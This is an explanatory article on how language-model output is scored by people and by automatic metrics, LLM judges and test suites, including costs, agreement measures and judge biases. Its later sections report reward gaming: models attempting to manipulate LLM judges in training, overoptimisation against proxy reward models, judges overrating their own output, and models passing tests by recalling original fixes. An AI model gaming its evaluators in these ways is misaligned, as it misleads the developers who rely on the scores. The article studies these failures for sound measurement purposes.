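# Human evaluation of language models alongside automatic metrics, and its cost

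## How model output is scored by machines and by people

Human evaluation of language models means having people read, compare or use a model's output and record their judgements. Automatic evaluation uses a program to score the output, which costs far less and takes less time. Developers use the two together to choose between models and to check whether a change made a model better or worse.

An output is a piece of text, code or other work that a model produced and that someone wants scored. A system is a model or one version of it. A rater is a person who judges outputs, whether a crowdworker, a domain expert or an ordinary user. A human label is one rater's recorded judgement of one output or one pair of outputs. An automatic score is any score computed without a person reading the output. For some automatic scores, a program compares the output with a reference, which is a correct or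 exemplary answer, usually written by a person.

Much of the evidence on how far human and automatic scores agree comes from machine translation. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs contests in which people and programs score the same translations, and it archives the results.

### Why researchers invented automatic scores

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation of translations was expensive, could take months, and required labour that nobody could reuse on the next version of the system. BLEU became the most widely used translation metric. Summarisation researchers faced the same problem. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of their field's main contest would take over 3,000 hours.

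Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, call human evaluation the most reliable way to assess translation, but too expensive and slow to use as a regular benchmark when new models appear every month. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the cost per thousand items at $1,000 or more for human evaluation, $10 to $50 for a language model acting as judge, and ten cents for an older similarity metric. These are rough figures from earlier literature, but the differences would still be large even if the figures were well off.

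### Four kinds of automatic score

The oldest kind of automatic metric counts word overlap with a reference text. BLEU works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, matching each n-gram in the reference at most once. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A system could inflate those shares by producing only the few words it was likely to get right, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the reference's length r. ROUGE instead measures the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, which suits summaries, where omission is a constant concern.

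Lin compares two outputs, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". Each output shares three of its four words with the reference, and one of its three word pairs ("the gunman"). BLEU computed only on single words and word pairs therefore gives both outputs √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5, although the second reverses who killed whom. A variant called ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of matching words in the right order, gives the first output 0.75 and the second 0.5.

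Learned metrics replace exact matching with a neural network's estimate of meaning or quality. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest. A language model turns every word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The program pairs each piece of the reference with the most similar piece of the output, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages those similarities. It then does the same from output to reference and combines the two averages. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", an error that matching by meaning is supposed to fix. Zhang and colleagues did not train BERTScore on human labels, but they did use human-judged translations to choose which layer of the network to take the vectors from.

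Other learned metrics train directly on human labels. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) converts the source sentence, the output and the reference into vectors, computes how they differ, and feeds the result to a small network. In its basic form, the whole model is trained to match the scores people gave as closely as possible. Google's MetricX takes the same approach with a larger model, and its 2025 version trains on ratings from WMT contests between 2015 and 2023. One sample input contains a Czech sentence, the British English reference "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", a translation that differs only in spelling "draught" as "draft", and a line specifying which human scoring scheme to imitate. The model returns a single number that predicts the score a human evaluation would have produced.

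A test suite is a set of programs that run an output, usually code, and report pass or fail. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. One test uses the list 3, 9 and 2, for which the correct answer is 9, and another uses −5 and −1, for which it is −1. A function that starts from zero and updates its answer whenever it finds a larger number passes the first test but fails the second, because it returns 0. A system's score is the share of problems on which its code passes every test. In most cases people still write or approve the tests, but no one has to judge the code.

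An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Typical prompts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) include one for rating helpfulness, accuracy and clarity with a whole number from 1 to 10, and one for choosing the better of two answers. A judge can also receive a reference to score against. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to score 480 responses because scoring them all by hand was impractical. The judge was given a written rubric and told to reply only with a single digit from 0 to 3. One expert then scored 50 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores.

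*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge as one model together with one prompt. *Dear Algo* (2026) also includes the rubric, the scale, the sampling settings and the cut-off score. On that view, evidence that a judge works applies only to the configuration tested, so a team that edits the prompt needs to check the judge again.

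### How people score output

Human evaluation takes four main forms. In a rating task, the rater scores each output on a scale, such as 0 to 100. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one example, the public site Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models and learn their names afterwards. In error marking, the rater highlights the faulty parts of a text and grades how serious each one is. Error span annotation (ESA), WMT's main method in 2025, adds an overall score at the end. In the fourth form, evaluators observe people using the system for a task and record whether they finish it, how long they take and what goes wrong.

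### Human labels underneath the automatic scores

Automatic metrics save human labour, but most of them still depend on human judgements. Papineni and colleagues argued for BLEU by showing that it correlated with human judgements, and Lin did the same for ROUGE. COMET and MetricX are trained on human labels. A team can prompt an LLM judge without collecting any labels, but careful developers use labels to tune these judges too. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built a translation judge from GPT-5.4 with no training. They tried many prompts and models, compared the resulting scores with human annotations from earlier WMT contests, and discarded the prompts that did no better than existing metrics.

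WMT (2026) treats human assessments as the "gold standard" in its contest for automatic scorers. In July 2026 the organisers removed English–Korean from the official list because they could not obtain human evaluations for it, and English–Japanese because they might not be able to. Programs could still have scored those translations, but without human evaluations nobody could have judged which programs scored them well.

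The validity of a test suite depends on whether its tests capture what the code should do, so a correlation with human opinion would add little. Other automatic scorers are judged by how well they agree with human raters. Because raters make mistakes, a scorer that catches an error the rater missed gets a lower score for it.

### Correlation, agreement and bias

Researchers compare automatic scores with human labels in several ways, and each can look good while another looks bad.

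Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's version measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the rank order. The form of Kendall's tau that WMT used in 2019 covers pairs of translations whose human scores differ by more than 25 points out of 100. It subtracts the number of pairs the metric puts in the wrong order or ties from the number it puts in the right order, then divides by the total. On English to German, Rei and colleagues report 0.248 for BLEU, 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.427 for the best version of COMET. This means BLEU scored the better translation higher in about 62% of pairs and COMET in about 71%, where chance would give 50%. These results are modest, given that pairs with closer human scores were excluded.

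A metric's reliability also depends on whether it is used to compare single sentences or whole systems. Errors on individual sentences partly cancel in an average, so a metric can be unreliable on single sentences and still rank systems correctly. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that scorers built on strong LLMs did best at ranking systems, while much older metrics did best at scoring individual segments.

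When labels are categories, the natural measure is agreement, which is how often two raters, or a rater and an LLM judge, give the same label. Raw agreement can make labelers seem more reliable than they are when most outputs belong to one category. The invented counts below show how a rater and an LLM judge sorted 100 outputs into acceptable and faulty.

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: faulty | Total |
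|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater: faulty | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 outputs out of 100. But if each had handed out labels at random, at the same rates, both would have chosen "acceptable" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "faulty" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

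κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a rater calls 80 of 100 outputs acceptable, a judge that calls all 100 acceptable agrees with the rater 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction for chance agreement to more than two sets of labels. Biskupski and Kleber use it to check whether a judge gives stable answers over repeated runs.

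Neither correlation nor kappa separates random error from bias. Random error scatters scores in both directions, and averaging shrinks it. If single scores are typically off by 20 points, to use an invented figure, the average of 100 independent scores is off by about 2, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.2. Bias is error in one direction, and it stays the same size however many outputs the program scores. Bias may not affect correlation at all, since a program that scored every output 23 points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

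Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured whether model judges gave repeatable scores separately from whether those scores were correct. Nine people and two small open models scored 300 GPT-2 responses on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model scored every response three times. One of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses. However, its scores were 23 points too high on average, and their correlation with the human average was only 0.275. Running this judge again would have added almost no information. Both judges were old models and GPT-2 is older still, so these results are weak evidence about current judges, but the distinction between a repeatable score and a correct one applies to any judge.

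How much a bias matters depends on the question. If a judge overrates versions A and B of an assistant by the same amount, the difference between their scores is still correct. If it overrates only B, perhaps because B writes longer answers and the judge rewards length, B can score higher even when A is better, and a larger test set will only make the wrong result look more certain.

### Measuring a model and training it

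Developers also collect human feedback to train models. They ask raters which of two outputs is better, then adjust the model to make outputs of the preferred kind more likely. The raters' task can be the same as in an evaluation, but an evaluation is meant to measure how good the model is without changing it.

Training can change what an evaluation score means, because LLM judges now supply training rewards as well as measurements. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for instance, has a judge compare two responses criterion by criterion and turns the result into a training signal. A model trained this way may improve in ways people would notice, or it may pick up whatever the judge overrates, and the judge's score will rise in both cases. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) added rules to its judge prompts against attempts to manipulate the judge, after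 such attempts appeared in early experiments.

Translation systems can exploit an automatic metric without any training, by generating several candidates and keeping the one the metric rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) therefore warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems, and that the human ranking would supersede it. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system in the following year's contest, with no preselection by automatic metrics.

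## What automatic scores measure well and which errors they miss

### Checkable answers, large gaps and regressions

Automatic scores are most reliable when an output is plainly right or wrong and a program can check it. A script that compares a number or a multiple-choice letter with the correct one applies the same rule to every output. LLM judges have also become good at questions of this kind, even when the answers are long. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several labeled datasets, including JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each matched about 96% of the JudgeBench labels, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.84 respectively. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched 67%, with a kappa of 0.31.

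The three judges perform much more similarly on MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers human experts preferred. On pairs that the experts didn't call a tie, the two newer models agreed with them 85% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. All three kappas were between 0.45 and 0.51. The newer models are far better than GPT-4o at recognising a correct answer but only slightly better at predicting a preference, perhaps because people disagree with each other about preferences.

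LLM judges also work well for narrow yes-or-no checks. Biskupski and Kleber gave judges 534 items and asked, for example, whether an answer contained personal information or could lead to physical harm. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models of at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the human labels. One annotator supplied all the labels, so the result shows agreement only with that person's reading of the criteria. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 49 studies and reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as documentation and information extraction, where the rubric leaves little to interpret.

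Automatic scores are also good at detecting large gaps between systems, because a large gap can outweigh a judge's bias. Suppose a judge favours system B by 7 points. System A will still win if it is really 20 points better, but not if it is only 4 points better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians and three LLM judges compared four systems' answers to clinical questions. The physicians clearly preferred OpenEvidence, a specialist tool, and the judges generally picked the same winner.

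Automatic scoring costs so little that developers can repeat it after every change to look for regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. The coding benchmark SWE-bench, whose problems come from resolved bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects, includes tests for regressions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests for each problem. The tests in one set fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. The regression tests pass both before and after a proper fix, so if one fails, the new code has broken something else. Developers can also use LLM judges to look for regressions in text. If the judge, its prompt and the questions stay the same, a sudden fall in the score is a reason to read some outputs.

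### Errors of word overlap

Word-overlap metrics give every word the same weight, although one wrong word can make an output dangerous. If the reference is "Take 10 mg twice daily", the output "Take 100 mg twice daily" shares four of its five words with the reference but multiplies the dose by ten. The correct paraphrase "Use ten milligrams two times a day" shares none. BLEU computed only on single words and word pairs gives the overdose √(4/5 × 2/4) ≈ 0.63 and the paraphrase 0. ROUGE on single words gives them 0.8 and 0. Full BLEU gives both 0 because neither contains a four-word sequence from the reference. A system that habitually words things differently from the people who wrote the references will consistently score too low, so a larger test set will not remove the error.

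Metrics that compare meaning should recognise "ten milligrams" as "10 mg". They are less certain to penalise "100 mg", because 10 and 100 appear in similar contexts and may have similar vectors. An LLM judge with the reference in its prompt is more likely to get both right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. Each method had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which experts had marked one correct and the other incorrect. Given an expert-written reference, even the weakest LLM judge did better than BLEU, ROUGE and every other metric in the comparison. Without a reference, some judges did no better than word overlap.

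### Position, length and self-preference

LLM judges also have biases. One is position bias, a tendency to favour the answer shown first or the answer shown second. To measure it, Norman and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders. A judge that responds only to the content will then choose the first position exactly half the time, and the bias is the distance from one half. It was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. For Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, it was 0.192, which means the judge chose the same position in about 69% of comparisons. Models from the same company can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125.

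Repeating a comparison in the same order does not expose position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave almost identical verdicts every time they saw the same pair in the same order. The usual precaution is to run every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the cost, and a judge with a strong position bias will return many ties, which provide little information.

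Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what they contain. Research from 2023 found a large bias, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. These results may conflict because *Judging the Judges* included answers padded with filler, which are presumably less common in ordinary collections of answers. Preferring the longer answer is also often correct. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

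Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to overrate its own outputs. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic self-preference when Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 graded answers to clinical cases. Feng and colleagues found strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although physicians had ranked its answers last on all five of their criteria. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one comparison because, as a judge, it had overrated its own work so much. A team therefore cannot assume that its judge is free of self-preference, and the simplest protection is to use a judge from a different model family than the systems under test.

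### Questions the judge cannot answer

Some self-preference may come from missing knowledge. A model that does not know the answer to a question is likely to write a wrong one, and will then have trouble recognising the mistake as a judge. *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues, tests how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers discarded the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had been able to answer the questions it was judging.

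The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa, when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Reference in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Expert-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, the judge was good at grading questions it could answer itself and poor at grading the rest. When it wrote its own reference first, it did slightly better on the questions it could answer but worse on the others, because it compared the outputs with its own wrong answer. Giving it an expert's reference fixed most of this problem. With an expert's reference, Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o, a much larger model, could without one.

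A reference helps the judges only when it is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked. With references that people had deliberately edited to contain an error, kappa fell to 0.21. A team can save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing references from scratch, but skipping the check is risky. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 of the references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench, and 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

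These judges date from 2024, and current models can answer far more of such questions, but the problem remains for harder ones. Evaluators write new tests because models have mastered the old ones, so a test hard enough to be informative will usually contain questions that the judge cannot answer either.

References do not solve the problem completely. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. This can occasionally help. In *No Free Labels*, a judge sometimes disregarded a reference that had been edited to be wrong and graded the answer correctly. But a judge may also disregard a correct reference, and the final score does not show which of these happened.

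### Agreement with specialists

In expert fields, the judge may lack knowledge and the errors may also be subtle. An early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski et al., 2024), compared GPT-4's preferences with those of professionals. They agreed 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, but the study used only 25 questions across both fields.

Current judges do better, though unevenly. Buckley and colleagues gave three leading models the scoring rubrics from published medical studies and compared the models' scores with physicians' scores on five tasks. The table shows the best of the three judges on each task, alongside how often physicians agreed with each other.

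| Task | Best judge | Judge and physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency-department cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| NEJM Healer cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Decisions about managing a patient | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

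The best judge matched the physicians on three tasks and fell short on two. But nobody knew beforehand which judge would be best, and a wrong choice could mean much lower agreement with the physicians. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with them 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 did so only 28 to 30% of the time. A judge can also score lower than physicians on one task and higher on another. Claude's scores averaged 17 points below the physicians' on the case conferences and 4 points above theirs on the emergency cases, so a correction based on one task would have made the scores on the other less accurate.

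Buckley and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the case conferences and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead of training the model helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A modest number of human labels can therefore make a small judge competitive with much larger ones, at least on tasks that resemble the training cases.

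The same researchers also found that a high score from such a judge can overstate how well a model diagnoses. They gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each case conference, which normally runs to about 1,080 words. The correct diagnosis was among GPT-5's ten suggestions in 42% of cases and came first in 12%. Giving credit for any of ten diagnoses rewards guessing, whether a physician or a program does the scoring.

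Judges also identify the best system more easily than they rank the others. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, the average Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking and the physicians' was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges gave −0.07. These figures are fragile because four systems make only six pairs, so swapping one pair on any one criterion changes tau by a third. The physicians also rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy. Two physicians who saw the same pair agreed about three-quarters of the time, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five criteria and 0.09 on the fifth. It is harder to dismiss as noise that GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, because the physicians clearly placed that model last. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians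 had accounts with it. Those ties weaken the evidence that OpenEvidence is the best system, but they do less to explain the disagreement about the other three.

For *FrontierFinance*, experts spent over two and a half hours grading each of the financial models, mostly large spreadsheets, that people and AI agents had built for ten tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same work with only a rough scoring guide, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.20. With a rubric of up to 140 criteria written by finance professionals, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the judge still consistently overrated the AI agents' work. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that an LLM's grades diverged substantially from those of the human examiners.

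Low agreement with specialists does not always mean the judge is wrong, because specialists also miss errors and disagree with each other. The review of 49 healthcare studies found that on complex reasoning tasks, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which compared research reports written by AI systems, GPT-5.5 as judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparison used ten pairs of reports, and the confidence interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so it does not show that the judge was better than an expert. It does suggest that a team should check how often its specialists agree with each other before rejecting a judge for disagreeing with them.

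### Code that passes its tests

A test suite avoids most of these problems because the code either passes or fails, but the tests cover only what their writers thought of. In March 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published a study of how much such tests miss. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes to accept, or merge, into a project's code. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. For each one, they recorded whether they would merge it or ask for revisions, and why.

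METR compared the share of problems on which a model passed the tests with the share on which maintainers would merge its code, counting every change that failed the tests as a rejection. The pass rate was higher by an average of 34.9 percentage points. Some of that gap reflects the maintainers' own inconsistency. When METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they would have merged only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which reduced the average gap to 24.2 points. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after this correction.

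The two gaps together imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged a little over 20%. That is about four in ten of the passing changes before the correction and somewhat under six in ten after it. The headline result depends on this correction, which is uncertain. The 68% comes from only 47 human-written changes, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins leave this out. A rough calculation that includes it puts the corrected gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes and approved them for that reason, in which case the true gap is smaller, but neither problem eliminates it.

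The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some changes contained bugs or did not properly fix the problem, others fixed it but broke something else, and the rest worked but were poorly written, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate hardly moved, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Judged by tests alone, this would have looked like a clear improvement. Pickiness about style explains only part of the result, because METR found a very similar gap when it also accepted changes that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

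METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Tests that reject correct code

Test suites can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them. OpenAI picked these problems because they were hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, but it would be about 16% even if all the other problems were sound.

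In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed before the tests checked its behavior. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. For one such problem, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

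METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. When it checked 31 failing changes for 27 problems, it found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid code. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because most code that fails is wrong, and OpenAI looked where wrongful failures were most likely. Wrongful failures matter more as models improve, because once a model solves nearly everything it fairly can, faulty tests cause a growing share of its remaining failures.

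OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others are so weak that incomplete fixes pass. AI agents supervised by a researcher found weak tests in 4.1% of the tasks, while human engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks always rejected correct code, scores could not have gone much above 70%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. They may have guessed or remembered details that the tasks left out, or the tests may have been too weak to reject incomplete fixes.

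Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a solution. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, add to the score of a solution that passes.

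FrontierCode tries to reduce both kinds of error, passing bad code and rejecting good code. To catch bad code that would pass ordinary tests, it checks whether a change touches files it should have left alone, and it runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail. The task authors also tried to pass with deliberately wrong solutions. To avoid rejecting good code, they wrote valid solutions that differed from the standard one, and an LLM adapts the tests to the names and wording each solution uses. Cognition reports 81% fewer wrong passes than on SWE-Bench Pro.

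One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 often used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The program behaves correctly for now, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new destination and the rest to the old one. The maintainer had made this flaw a reason to reject the change.

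The maintainers still supply human judgement, but only once, when they write the criteria that programs then apply to any number of solutions. An LLM grades the code's quality against those criteria, so the weaknesses of LLM judges can affect the grades. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, which again tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

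### Failures that appear only in use

Metrics, judges and test suites usually score a finished output, but a good score does not guarantee that someone can use it. In *FrontierFinance*, experts gave Claude Opus 4.6's financial models an average score of 61.8%, but judged that six of the ten would take longer to repair than to rebuild from scratch.

Other failures occur only in conversation. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations. They asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use.

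When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it did not reach the users. Users left out symptoms that mattered, and when a model did mention the right condition, they did not always recognise it among the other suggestions.

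To save money, Bean and colleagues tried having a second model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict where real people would go wrong. A model playing a patient has the whole description in its prompt and tends to relay it clearly, whereas a worried person may mention a headache and forget the stiff neck. The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user has left out. Exam questions and simulated patients did not reveal the problem in the older models, so developers will need to watch real people use the newer ones to find out whether it persists.

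## What happens to a score once models are tuned to it

An automatic score can agree well with human judgments one year and poorly the next, even if the program that computes it has not changed. This happens when developers use the score to train systems or to choose between outputs. Any high score reflects both real quality and the scorer's error, so selecting for high scores selects for both. Researchers call the result overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

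### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to tune outputs to a score is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one a metric or LLM judge scores highest.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge's score equals an answer's quality plus a random error, and that quality and error each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Across all answers, score and quality correlate at 0.71. If a model writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will typically score 25 points above average but be only 12.5 points better. The other half of the apparent gain is the judge's error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the real gain in a case like this is the gain in score multiplied by V/(V + E), where V is the variance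 of the quality and E the variance of the error.

Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality. Among the winning answers to many such prompts, the correlation is only about 0.48, because the winners all have high scores, which vary less than the scores of ordinary answers. A team that checks its judge on unselected answers will therefore overestimate how well the judge works on the answers users receive.

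In this example, generating more candidates always improves the chosen answer, but by less each time. Quality can fall only if the judge's errors grow as its scores rise. Length is a typical cause. Longer answers may usually be more informative in ordinary data, so a judge trained on that data learns to reward length. Strong selection then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and the extra length is padding.

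### A score that rises while quality falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of tuning a language model to a score. Human raters would have cost too much for the number of labels they needed, so they used a reward model instead, which is a language model that gives each answer a number predicting how much people would like it. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tuned a language model to each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

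As the tuning became stronger, the proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, reached a peak and fell. For best-of-n, the gold scores fit this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the average gain in gold score over the original model, in standard deviations. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain diminishes as d increases. Both come from fitting the curve to the data, and larger proxies had a smaller β.

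The gold score peaks at a distance d = α/2β from the starting model, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best choice is about 150 candidates, which improves the gold score by 1 standard deviation. Choosing from 22,000 candidates improves it by only 0.75, although the proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β log d), and the model had to move much further from its starting point to reach the same gain.

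A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

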